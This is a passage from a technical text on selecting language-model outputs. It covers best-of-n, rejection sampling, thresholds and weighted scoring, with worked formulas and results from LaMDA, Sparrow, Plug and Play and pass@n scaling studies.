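Average accuracy counts all ranking mistakes equally, including those that don't change which sample best-of-n selects. If a discriminator confuses the worst candidate with the second worst, the output stays the same. Accuracy among the highest scores matters most, and it matters more as the pool grows. The chance that the selected sample scores in the top 1% of the generator's possible answers is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 4% for a pool of four, 15% for 16 and 47% for 64.

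Suppose every answer in that top 1% is bad, and the discriminator orders everything else perfectly. Only 2% of random pairs include one of these bad answers, so the discriminator's pairwise accuracy is still about 98%. But with a pool of 64, it returns a bad answer almost half the time.

For a discriminator that only answers yes or no, *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) derives how often best-of-n returns a good text. Let p be the base rate, α the share of bad texts that get a yes, and β the share of good texts that get a no. The chance that a candidate gets a yes is q = (1 − p)α + p(1 − β), and the accuracy of best-of-n is

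[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ] · p(1 − β)/q + (1 − q)ⁿ · pβ/(1 − q)

The first term covers pools with at least one yes, where the system returns one of the approved texts at random, and the second covers pools with none. As n grows, the second term shrinks to zero and accuracy approaches p(1 − β)/q, the share of approved texts that are good. The next table applies the formula with a base rate of 10%.

| Bad texts approved (α) | Good texts missed (β) | Accuracy at n = 16 | Limit for large n |
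|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 62% | 68% |
| 5% | 1% | 63% | 69% |
| 1% | 5% | 76% | 91% |

The classifiers in the last two rows would both be 97% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad texts. But the one that approves fewer bad texts is far better for selecting samples, because the pool contains nine bad texts for every good one, and when a classifier rejects a good text, there is often another to use instead.

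Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, looked for failures at the top of the ranking in real pools of 32 answers each, across 65 combinations of task and reward model. Such failures were rare, and all occurred in code generation. A statistic based only on the highest-scoring answers predicted where a smaller pool would help, but average ranking accuracy predicted this about as well, so it is still a useful warning sign for pools of this size. The data provide no evidence about larger pools, which reach further into the top scores.

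Frick and colleagues, who created those pools, had already found weak results on code. One reward model, internLM2-7B, chose the correct answer in 73% of pairs on competition mathematics but in only 44% on Python problems, which is worse than guessing.

### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Developers often consult benchmarks because trying every discriminator on their own task takes a lot of compute. RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so random scoring would succeed 25% of the time. Malik and colleagues compared the benchmark scores of 113 reward models with their best-of-16 results on seven other tasks and found a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation.

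*ToolRM* (2025) reports a similar result for models that call software tools. Across 11 reward models and six generators, scores on its benchmark had an average correlation of 0.84 with best-of-32 results, ranging from 0.62 to 0.94 depending on the generator.

High correlations like these depend partly on how different the tested models are. Malik and colleagues list results for 17 reward models, including three that they deliberately trained on reversed preferences. The correlation works out at 0.91 for all 17 but 0.65 without those three, so the benchmark separates good reward models from terrible ones more reliably than it separates good ones from each other. There are exceptions, though. One of the deliberately bad models, with a benchmark score of 41.4, reached 49.8 in best-of-16, slightly higher than the 49.2 reached by a model with a benchmark score of 65.8.

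The generator in that comparison was also a fairly weak 8-billion-parameter model. Malik and colleagues tried stronger generators, but so many of the 16 answers were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. The 0.87 figure may therefore not hold for the sets of similar answers that current assistants produce.

Other studies found little or no relation. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow an individual user's preferences, compared how reward models ranked on three benchmarks with how they ranked in best-of-n. The rank correlation was 0.26 for its own benchmark and 0.09 for the other two. These coefficients are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, so they are rough estimates.

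Li and colleagues used their linear discriminators to pick the best of 16 samples for image captioning and questions about images, and found that a discriminator's benchmark accuracy did not predict how much it improved the results. On hard questions where the generator's most common answer was often wrong, the smaller discriminator's picks beat the most common answer by 10.8 points. The larger discriminator, which had the higher benchmark score, beat it by only 7.2.

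According to *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026), when someone uses a score to choose among K options, a correlation r rules out the largest possible loss only if 1 − r² is below about 2.92/K. For a choice among 113 reward models, r would have to exceed 0.987, so a correlation of 0.87 does not rule out that loss. This limit applies to the worst scores that could produce such a correlation, and typical results can be much better.

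Viola also analysed the pools from Frick and colleagues, treating each of 14 scorers on each of five tasks as a separate test, with a simple length rule as one of the scorers. In 30 of the 70 tests, best-of-32 did worse than always returning the sample in the same position, such as the seventh answer to every question, with the position chosen in hindsight. Since the samples are interchangeable, this baseline is random choice plus some luck from that choice of position, so losing to it is a poor result for the discriminators.

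The same analysis supports comparing scorers by their pairwise accuracy within each question, which is how often they score a correct answer above an incorrect one. Viola ranked the scorers by how much accuracy they lost in selection and checked which statistic best reproduced that ranking. Pairwise accuracy had a median rank correlation of 0.86 with the ranking, compared with 0.64 for the correlation between scores and correctness across all questions. A developer who can check some answers can measure pairwise accuracy on the generator's own pools.

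Those checked answers can also serve as training data. Li and colleagues used automatic checks to label a generator's own outputs, then retrained a linear discriminator on 3,462 pairs of successes and failures. Using it to choose the best of 16 samples reduced the share of captions that mentioned an absent object by 5.1 percentage points compared with the generator's ordinary output. The discriminators trained on altered captions had not improved that measure. The retrained discriminator was nevertheless the least accurate on a standard benchmark, at 61.5% against 66.9% and 68.2% for the others. Li and colleagues used the same object check to label training data and to measure the outcome, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of caption error.

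## Choosing from the pool: thresholds, top scores and weighted sums

After the discriminator scores the candidates, the system needs a rule for choosing an output. Four rules are common, and they differ most when every candidate is bad.

| Rule | What it returns | If no candidate is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| First past a threshold | The first draw that scores above a fixed value | Nothing, so the system keeps drawing or uses a stock reply |
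| Top score | The highest-scoring of n candidates | The least bad candidate |
| Filter, then rank | The highest-ranked candidate among those that pass a threshold on another attribute | Nothing, if they all fail the filter |
| Weighted sum | The candidate with the highest total over several attributes | The highest total, even if that candidate does very badly on one attribute |

Dathathri and colleagues used an early form of filter-then-rank. They discarded repetitive samples, identified by a low average distinct-n score over single words, pairs and triples, and ranked the rest by topic or sentiment.

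### Rejection sampling matches the target exactly

Rejection sampling is less common than these four rules, but it is the only one that reproduces the target distribution p(x | a). The program draws a text x, accepts it with probability p(a | x), and otherwise draws again. The proof takes three steps:

1. A single draw produces x with probability p(x), and the program then accepts it with probability p(a | x). The probability of both is p(x) · p(a | x).
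2. Adding this up over all texts gives the probability that a draw ends in acceptance, which is the base rate p(a).
3. Among accepted draws, the share that are x is therefore p(x) · p(a | x) / p(a). By Bayes' rule, this equals p(x | a).

The draws are independent, so each one succeeds with probability p(a) regardless of earlier rejections, and a run takes 1/p(a) draws on average. That is 2.2 draws for the hotel generator, whose base rate is 0.455, and 100 draws for an attribute with a base rate of 1%.

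The number of draws needed to get an acceptance can also be used to estimate the acceptance rate. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) points out that this number is an unbiased estimate of one over the acceptance rate, but its inverse is a biased estimate of the rate itself. If the true acceptance rate is 10%, the inverse averages about 26%. Dividing total acceptances by total draws avoids the problem.

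The proof works for any acceptance probability r(x) between 0 and 1. *Controllable and Compositional Generation with Latent-Space Energy-Based Models* (2021) gives the general result that accepted samples follow p(x) · r(x), divided by the average of r. Rejection sampling therefore depends on the values of the scores, while best-of-n depends only on their order. For example, squaring the three hotel scores raises the share of the lovely hotel from 42% to 59%. Dividing all the scores by ten leaves the shares unchanged but makes the program draw ten times as many texts. If the discriminator's probabilities are wrong, rejection sampling still samples exactly from the target they define, but that target is wrong.

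A hard threshold is the special case in which r(x) is 1 for texts that pass and 0 for the rest. The output distribution is then the generator's, with the failing texts removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to add to 1. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that makes every output pass.

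Other ways of enforcing a constraint change the output distribution more than filtering does. Suppose a generator writes "quiet" half the time. The other half, it writes "very", followed by "bad" nine times in ten and "good" once in ten. Filtering out every text that contains "bad" leaves "quiet" as 91% of the outputs and "very good" as 9%. Blocking "bad" during generation instead forces "good" after every "very", so "very good" makes up half the outputs. Kim and colleagues note that fine-tuning on filtered samples never brings a token's probability to exactly zero, so it cannot guarantee that outputs meet the constraint.

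They also prove that, if P ≠ NP, some filtered distributions have no efficient token-by-token equivalent. In the proof, a generator writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a filter checks the solution. To match the filtered output, a model would have to determine whether the puzzle has a solution while still writing the puzzle, whereas the filter only has to check the finished answer.

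### Taking the top score does not

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the distribution that best-of-n samples from. Let F(x) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of n draws scores no higher than x only if all n of them do, which has probability F(x)ⁿ. In the same way, the best draw scores strictly lower than x with probability F⁻(x)ⁿ. If no two texts tie, the difference is the probability that best-of-n returns x:

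p_n(x) = F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ

For example, the station has F = 0.8 and F⁻ = 0.3, so a pool of two returns it with probability 0.64 − 0.09 = 0.55. The table gives the formula's results for all three continuations.

| Continuation | Target p(x \| a) | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 5 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station | 54.9% | 50.0% | 55.0% | 48.5% | 32.5% | 1.2% |
| Noisy hotel | 3.3% | 30.0% | 9.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
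| Lovely hotel | 41.8% | 20.0% | 36.0% | 48.8% | 67.2% | 98.8% |

No pool size reproduces the target column, although two and three come close. As n grows further, best-of-n becomes more likely to return the generator's highest-scoring text, even if its score is only slightly higher than the others. Suppose half of a generator's texts score 0.97 and the other half 0.98. Rejection sampling returns a text from the higher-scoring half 50.3% of the time, which is reasonable for such a small difference, while best-of-16 does so 99.998% of the time.

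Rejection sampling multiplies the probability of a text x by p(a | x) / p(a), which is never more than one over the base rate, p(a). Best-of-n can multiply the probability of a rare, top-scoring text by almost n, and n has no upper limit. Softer rules, which choose at random but favour high scores, fall between the two.

### When to stop drawing

Each extra candidate adds less than the one before. A text's rank, from 0 to 1, is the share of the generator's possible texts that score below it. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) uses the fact that the best of n draws has an average rank of n/(n + 1), which is 0.80 for a pool of four, 0.94 for 16 and 0.98 for 64.

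A threshold can reach the same average rank as best-of-n with fewer draws, because the program stops at the first good text. If it accepts the first text ranked above t, it makes 1/(1 − t) draws on average, and the accepted text has an average rank halfway between t and 1. With t = 0.9, that is 10 draws for an average rank of 0.95, where best-of-n needs 19. In general, matching the average rank of best-of-n takes (n + 1)/2 draws on average, just over half of n.

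Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, connect this to a classic puzzle called Pandora's box, in which someone pays to open boxes with random prizes and may keep the best one. If each draw costs c, the best threshold τ is the value at which one more draw would gain, on average, exactly what it costs:

E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c

Here v is the value of the next draw. When a draw's value is its rank, the left side equals (1 − τ)²/2, so a cost of 0.005 per draw gives the threshold of 0.9 used above. A lower cost raises the threshold.

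In practice the program has only a text's raw score, which does not show how the text ranks among all those the generator might produce and is not comparable across prompts. Kalayci and colleagues therefore estimate the distribution of scores separately for each prompt. After a minimum number of draws, their program fits a curve to the scores above the median and uses it to estimate the 99th percentile. It stops sampling when the best score so far is close enough to that estimate.

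Tests of this method used 200 prompts, four generators of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models, with 960 responses drawn for every combination. At the stricter quality targets, the method matched best-of-n with 15–35% fewer generations. The ideal rule saves almost half, and part of the difference is probably because the method has to learn each prompt's distribution from the same draws. When both methods averaged the same number of draws, the adaptive one won more than 54% of comparisons in most cost settings, a fairly small advantage.

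### When no candidate is acceptable

A threshold at the 99th percentile selects texts that score well relative to the generator's other samples for the same prompt. If the generator cannot answer the question, the selected texts will still be wrong. Reward models have the same limitation, because they are trained only to predict which of two responses is better, and both may be useless.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, change the training data to fix this. Their annotators can reject all the responses, a choice known in economics as the outside option. The model gives each response a score R and fixes the score of the outside option at 0. The probability that an annotator chooses response i out of J is then

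P(i) = e^R_i / (1 + e^R₁ + … + e^R_J)

The 1 in the denominator is e⁰, the term for the outside option, which has a score of 0. If two responses score −1 and −2, an annotator would reject both 67% of the time, choose the first 24% of the time and choose the second 9% of the time. An ordinary reward model would learn only that the first is one point better. With the outside option included, a positive score means that a response offered alone is more likely to be chosen than rejected.

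Balancing the training data shifts this zero point. Suppose annotators see one response at a time and reject 20% of them, and a developer balances the data so that half the examples are rejections. Every learned score then drops by ln 4, or about 1.4, so a response that should score 1 scores −0.4 and falls below a threshold at zero. The ranking stays the same, so balancing does not affect best-of-n, but the threshold would discard many good responses. Rho and Lee therefore advise against balancing the data and suggest reading a high rejection rate as a sign that the generator is weak.

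One selection rule splits the budget into small batches. After each batch, the program returns the best candidate if it passes the threshold. If the budget runs out first, the program can decline to answer or pass the request to a person. In a test on film-review sentiment, a strict version returned 70% fewer unacceptable texts than best-of-n. A version tuned for speed was 22% faster on average. These gains came from different settings, so a user cannot have both at once.

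With plain best-of-n, the number of false acceptances more than doubled as the pool grew from 1 to 32. A threshold can have a similar problem. Suppose the discriminator wrongly approves 5% of unacceptable texts, and the generator produces only unacceptable texts for a certain prompt. The chance that at least one passes is 5% with one draw and 81% with 32. A program that keeps drawing until something passes will eventually return a bad text for that prompt. Limiting the number of draws therefore protects quality as well as saving computation. Some systems set the limit very low, including one toxicity filter that allows only four draws.

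### Combining several attributes

Most applications require more than one attribute. A chat reply should be safe, sensible and useful, and the candidate that does best on one of these may do badly on another.

A weighted sum lets a high score on one attribute make up for a low score on another. This suits attributes that people would trade, such as detail against brevity. It suits safety less well, because few developers would accept a dangerous reply even if it were very interesting. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) points out that weights for conflicting goals are hard to choose, and argues for maximising one main attribute and requiring only that the others reach a threshold. This approach comes from Herbert Simon, who found that people making decisions often settle for "good enough" on most criteria.

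The same paper shows how to pick a threshold instead. It sampled 20 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with a harmlessness reward model, whose scores ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses scoring above −12 to be harmless. The paper's own method, which builds on this result, works token by token, but the same threshold could filter finished candidates. Some harmful responses would still pass, and −12 may be too strict for some requests and too lax for others.

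Multiplying scores is a third option. If two attributes are independent once the text is fixed, the probability that a text has both is p(a₁ | x) · p(a₂ | x), and rejection sampling can use this product as its acceptance probability. *Accelerating Antimicrobial Discovery with Controllable Deep Generative Models and Molecular Dynamics* (2020) applies this to molecules, with a separate classifier for each desired property. The number of samples needed depends on how often the properties occur together. If 10% of samples have one property and 10% have another, the share with both can be anywhere between 0% and 10%.

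Sparrow, a dialogue agent described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), also multiplies scores. It generates eight replies, four of them with the help of web search results, and ranks them by

score = e^r / (e^r + e^r̄) · (q₁ · q₂ · … · q_k)^(1/k)

In this formula, r is the reply's score from a preference model, r̄ is the average preference score on a validation set, and q_i is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule i. The first factor is 0.5 for an average reply and 0.73 for a reply that scores one point above average. The second factor is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities.

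Unlike a sum, a product is zero whenever one factor is zero, but taking the root greatly reduces the penalty for a factor that is merely low. If all 23 of Sparrow's rules enter the formula, a reply that certainly follows 22 of them but has only a 1% chance of following the last gets a geometric mean of 0.01^(1/23), or 0.82. With a preference score one point above average, its total is 0.60, more than the 0.50 of an average reply that follows every rule, whereas a threshold on each rule would have discarded the first reply.

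### LaMDA: a complete pipeline

LaMDA, Google's 2022 chat model, combines most of these parts: a filter on one attribute, a weighted sum of three others, and training on selected text.

A single model serves as both generator and discriminator. To teach it to score replies, Thoppilan and colleagues wrote each rating as a continuation of the dialogue. A training example consists of the context, a marker that opens the reply, the reply itself, the name of an attribute and a rating of 1 or 0. If the context is "What's up?" and the reply is "not much.", the example might end with "sensible" and a 1. The loss is computed only on the rating. At run time, the system adds the attribute's name to a finished reply and reads off the probability that the next token is the desired rating. This takes little computation because the model has already processed the context and the reply while generating them.

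The ratings came from crowdworkers. For quality, they held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, each 14 to 30 turns long, and other workers labelled the replies. The paper gives the dataset's size as 121,000 turns in one place and 61,000 in another, perhaps because only the model's half of each conversation was labelled. Five workers judged whether a reply was sensible, specific and interesting, and at least three had to say yes. Sensibleness alone would have been a poor target, because a program that replies "I don't know" to every question and "Ok" to everything else scores 70% on it.

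To collect safety data, crowdworkers held another 8,000 conversations, totaling 48,000 turns. Some were ordinary chats, some touched on sensitive topics, and in some the workers tried to make the model break its safety rules. A reply counted as safe if, for each rule, at least two of three workers found no violation.

When LaMDA answers a user, it generates several replies and discards those whose predicted safety is below a threshold. It ranks the rest by

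3 · P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

The team chose the triple weight because it worked well for all the metrics. When workers labelled the replies, one that was not sensible automatically counted as not specific, and one that was not specific counted as not interesting. A reply earns 0 points if it is not sensible, 3 if it is only sensible, 4 if it is also specific and 5 if it is all three. If the predicted probabilities are accurate, the weighted sum equals the reply's expected points. A bland reply that is certainly sensible scores 3, the same as a reply with a 60% chance of being sensible, specific and interesting and a 40% chance of making no sense.

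The paper does not give the safety threshold or explain what LaMDA does when every reply falls below it. The following invented example uses a threshold of 0.9.

| Reply | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Sum, weight 3 | Sum, weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.00 | 4.80 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 3.70 | 5.30 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.65 | 6.55 |
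| D | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 3.55 | 5.45 |

Reply C has the highest sum, but the filter discards it, so B wins with 3.70. If the weight on sensibleness rises from 3 to 5, D beats B by 5.45 to 5.30. The two replies tie at a weight of 4.

The threshold matters just as much. At 0.98, the filter would also remove B, and D would win with the original weights. At 0.995, it would remove every reply. Without a filter, the weighted sum would have to include safety with a weight above 2.6 for B to beat C, and a different set of replies would need a different weight.

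Developers can also add terms by hand. For a version of LaMDA that recommended music, the team ranked replies with YouTube links higher.

Thoppilan and colleagues then used the same discriminators to select training data. They scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training data, kept the 800,000 that did well on safety and quality, and fine-tuned the generator on them. The table compares the resulting system with the pre-trained model, both at 137 billion parameters. Crowdworkers judged the replies, and the safety test used conversations designed to provoke unsafe replies.

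| Share of replies judged | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned, filtered and reranked |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2% | 92.8% |
| Specific | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| Interesting | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Safe | 88.0% | 94.6% |

The share of unsafe replies fell from 12.0% to 5.4%. Model size mattered much less for safety. The finished LaMDA with 2 billion parameters, which had also learned to use a search tool, gave safe replies 93.8% of the time, well above the rate for the pre-trained model with 137 billion.

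It is unclear how much of this came from choosing among replies. The fine-tuned system had a safety filter and a new ranking rule, but its generator had also been trained on 800,000 selected turns and would have produced better replies even without ranking. The pre-trained baseline also chose among samples, drawing 16 replies and picking one by its probability and length. Separating the effects would require testing the pre-trained generator with the new filter and ranking, and the fine-tuned generator with the old ranking, but the paper reports neither combination.

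## When the generator rarely produces the attribute

Ranking can only return a text that the generator has produced. When the attribute is rare, most of the computation goes into generating samples until one is suitable.

### The size of the pool

A single draw lacks the attribute with probability 1 − p, where p is the base rate. Because the draws are independent, all n of them lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the pool holds at least one suitable text is therefore

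1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance that at least one of n independent samples has the attribute, (1 − p)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05, where p is the base rate. This gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up. When p is small, n is close to 3/p, so halving the base rate roughly doubles the number of samples needed.

| Base rate | Chance with 16 draws | Draws for 50% | Draws for 95% | Draws for 99% | Cost at 95% |
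|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 1 | 5 | 7 | $0.005 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 7 | 29 | 44 | $0.03 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 69 | 299 | 459 | $0.30 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 | $3.00 |

The last column assumes an invented price of a tenth of a cent to generate and score one text. Three dollars may be acceptable for a candidate drug molecule but not for a chat reply. Drawing texts in parallel is faster but costs the same. Stopping at the first suitable text cuts the average to 1/p draws, about a third as many, if the program can recognise a suitable text.

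Coverage is the probability that the generator gives to the texts one would want selected. When a text either has the attribute or lacks it, coverage is the base rate. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that with an imperfect reward model, coverage limits what any selection method can achieve, however many samples it draws.

If the base rate is zero, sampling a larger pool does not help. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave eight small models from the Pythia family 10,000 attempts at each problem in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks. None of the models solved any problem, perhaps because their training data contained little code. This result does not prove that the base rates were zero, because a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average would still fail all 10,000 attempts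 37% of the time.

### Several attributes at once

If a text needs several attributes and they occur independently, their base rates multiply. When three attributes each occur in 30% of texts, only 2.7% of texts have all three, and a 95% chance of getting at least one such text takes 110 draws. With ten attributes at 50% each, one text in 1,024 has all ten, and the same chance takes 3,067 draws. The same multiplication applies when an attribute has to hold in every part of a long text.

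Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, measured how well language models follow several instructions at once. They added between one and ten compatible instructions, such as a required keyword or a length limit, to each of 216 writing tasks, and used a program to check every instruction. The ten models they tested followed most individual instructions, but the share of responses that followed all of them fell steadily as the number of instructions grew. Success on each individual instruction also fell, so multiplying the success rates for instructions given alone would overestimate how often a response follows them all.

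In one comparison, 57.4% of responses followed all five of their instructions, about what we would expect if each instruction were followed 89.5% of the time, independently of the others. GPT-4o, used as a judge, approved 81.5% of the responses. It must therefore have approved more than half of those that broke an instruction, so it would be a poor tool for finding fully compliant responses when they are rare.

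Success rates also fall steeply for code as the number of instructions grows. According to *SWE-IF* (2025), even the best models followed a single instruction less than 90% of the time, and most leading models met all their instructions less than half the time when given three or more.

### The Plug and Play experiment

In the classic test of ranking when the generator's samples rarely have the attribute, Dathathri and colleagues compared four ways of generating text with GPT-2: taking one sample, ranking several samples, taking one sample with steering (adjusting the generator's activations as it writes), and ranking several steered samples.

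For topics, the team crossed seven subjects, including science, religion and the military, with 20 neutral openings such as "In summary" and "The issue focused on". Each variant generated three texts per combination, 420 in total. For sentiment, each variant generated 45 positive and 45 negative texts from 15 openings such as "The potato". Nine paid annotators compared the variants in pairs without knowing which was which. Three annotators judged each pair, with "both" and "neither" allowed as answers, and the majority decided. Annotators also rated each text's fluency from 1 to 5. The team measured perplexity with GPT, an older language model.

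| Target and variant | Match | Fluency | Perplexity | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: one sample | 11.1% | 3.60 | 39.9 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Topic: ranked | 15.8% | 3.68 | 38.4 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Topic: steered | 46.9% | 3.39 | 43.6 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Topic: steered and ranked | 51.7% | 3.52 | 44.0 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Sentiment: one sample | 19.3% | 3.54 | 42.1 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
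| Sentiment: ranked | 41.5% | 3.65 | 44.6 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment: steered | 39.6% | 2.79 | 41.8 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment: steered and ranked | 73.7% | 3.29 | 46.6 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

(The paper's prose swaps the first two topic figures, but its tables give them in this order.)

Ranking alone did not reduce fluency, because it returns text that the unmodified generator wrote. Steering reduced it, especially for sentiment, but ranking the steered texts recovered much of the loss. The differences in perplexity are much smaller than the standard deviation across individual texts, which is 25 to 40.

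### Was the base rate to blame?

Dathathri's team attributed the weak topic result to a low base rate. One way to test this explanation is to calculate how well a perfect ranker would have done with the same pools.

The paper's appendix gives a pool size of ten. If every prompt had the average base rate, the pool would contain at least one on-topic text with probability 1 − 0.889¹⁰, or 69%, and at least one text with the right sentiment with probability 1 − 0.807¹⁰, or 88%. The ranker reached 15.8% for topic and 41.5% for sentiment.

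The first of these ceilings is too high, though. For sentiment, the team kept one text from each of three pools, but for topics it kept the best three texts from a single pool of ten. At a base rate of 11.1%, only 9% of such pools contain at least three on-topic texts. A perfect ranker would keep every on-topic text in the pool, up to three, so on average 36% of the texts it kept would be on topic.

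Base rates also differed between attributes. The next table shows the same calculation for each one, including clickbait, a style the team tested with the same set-up as sentiment.

| Attribute | Scorer | One sample | Ranked | Perfect ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Word list | 24.4% | 28.9% | 71% |
| Politics | Word list | 20.0% | 35.6% | 61% |
| Computers | Word list | 8.3% | 15.6% | 27% |
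| Space | Word list | 7.2% | 5.0% | 24% |
| Legal | Word list | 6.7% | 11.2% | 22% |
| Religion | Word list | 5.2% | 7.4% | 17% |
| Military | Word list | 4.4% | 5.0% | 15% |
| Clickbait | Trained classifier | 36.3% | 48.9% | 99% |
| Negative sentiment | Trained classifier | 34.8% | 54.8% | 99% |
| Positive sentiment | Trained classifier | 3.7% | 28.1% | 31% |

Positive sentiment had the lowest base rate of all ten attributes and gained the most from ranking, 24.4 points, so the base rate alone is unlikely to explain the gains. Science started at 24.4% and gained only 4.5 points, a tenth of the possible gain.

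The difference between the scorers probably explains more of the gap. The sentiment scorer was a trained classifier, while the topic scorer added up the probabilities that the generator gave to words on a fixed list. The military list includes "front", "major", "private" and "leave", so an article about parental leave in the private sector could score well. For the space topic, ranking made the results slightly worse.

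The steered topic texts support the same conclusion. With steering, 46.9% were on topic, and at that average rate a perfect ranker keeping three of ten would have reached about 97%. Ranking by word list reached 51.7%. Steering had quadrupled the base rate, but ranking added only 4.8 points, about the same as the 4.7 it added without steering. In the sentiment runs, ranking still added 34 points even though one classifier was used for both steps. The small gain on topic is therefore probably not just a result of steering having already pushed every candidate towards the list, leaving the list little to distinguish.

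These ceilings are rough estimates. A rate of 3.7% among 45 positive texts amounts to fewer than two texts, and if the true rate were 7%, the ceiling would be 52%. Some openings probably suit a topic better than others, which would lower the ceilings. The annotators also judged texts in pairs, so a text's result depended partly on the text it was paired with. For example, steered and ranked sentiment texts scored 73.7% in the main comparison, but 70.0% and 61.1% against two other systems. The base rate clearly limited the results on a topic like military, where even a perfect ranker would have reached only about 15%, but it does not explain why ranking achieved so little on science.

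### How pass@n grows when prompts are uneven

Tasks with an exact check allow a cleaner test, because researchers can draw thousands of samples and count the successes. The next table compares the measured pass@n (the share of problems with at least one correct answer among n samples) with the value the formula gives for the average base rate. The first three rows come from Brown and colleagues, and the last uses the GPT-5.5 results from Kwok and colleagues.

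| Generator and task | One sample | Pool | Measured pass@n | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 10,000 | 7.1% | 86% |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 10,000 | 57% | over 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite (software bugs) | 15.9% | 250 | 56% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5, Terminal-Bench V2 | 83.1% | 5 | 92.1% | over 99.9% |

The gains from sampling are large, but far smaller than the formula predicts. The formula is correct for a single prompt but fails when applied to the average base rate, because base rates differ between prompts. If one prompt has a base rate of 20% and another has a base rate of zero, the average is 10%, and the formula gives a 95% chance of success with 29 draws. But the first prompt almost always succeeds and the second never does, so the true average success rate is about 50%.

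Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula is an upper bound when p varies across prompts. The miss probability (1 − p)ⁿ is a convex function of p, meaning that its graph curves upwards, so its average across prompts is at least its value at the average p. The more p varies, the further the true success probability can fall below the formula's value.

If base rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, the average miss rate after n draws is the integral of (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 1/(n + 1). Reaching an average 95% chance of at least one sample with the attribute then takes 19 draws, compared with 5 if every prompt had a base rate of 0.5. Halving the remaining failures requires roughly doubling the number of draws, whereas one extra draw would be enough if every prompt had a base rate of 0.5.

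Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) derived the general rule in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. If the share of problems with a base rate below p shrinks in proportion to p^b as p approaches zero, the average miss rate falls in proportion to n^(−b) for large n. Halving the miss rate then takes four times as many draws when b = 0.5, and sixteen times as many when b = 0.25. They checked this on 128 MATH problems with the Pythia models. The miss rate on each problem fell exponentially, as expected from the formula, but the average followed the slower power law because some problems had tiny base rates.

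Developers can also use this to forecast the benefit of a large pool without drawing it. They can estimate each problem's base rate from a modest number of samples, fit a curve to the spread of those rates, and calculate pass@n from that fit. In tests on synthetic data, this method's error in estimating the exponent b was about a tenth of the error from extending the pass@n curve directly.

Nor does each pool size need fresh samples. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses the standard estimate from N draws of which c are correct:

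pass@k ≈ 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of N, so the fraction is the share of possible pools of size k that contain no correct answer. If 4 of 256 draws are correct, the estimated chance that a pool of 16 contains at least one correct answer is 23%.

### Finding the one good text

Brown's team also tested whether a learned selector could pick out the correct answers that extra sampling produced. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the share of problems with at least one correct sample (pass@n) rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of the best of three selection methods rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The methods used a reward model that scored highly on a standard benchmark, a majority vote, or both. The later samples mostly added correct answers to problems where such answers were rare, and the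 selectors missed them.

*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found the same pattern in small pools. On a hard set of geometry problems, increasing the pool from 8 to 16 samples raised pass@n from 60.3% to 68.9%, while a learned selector's accuracy stayed at about 38%.

Majority voting is also limited, because it returns the most common answer even when that answer is wrong. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 answers from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to each of 500 MATH problems. At least one answer was correct on 88% of the problems, but the accuracy of the majority vote levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. Drawing more samples only makes the vote more certain to return the model's most common answer.

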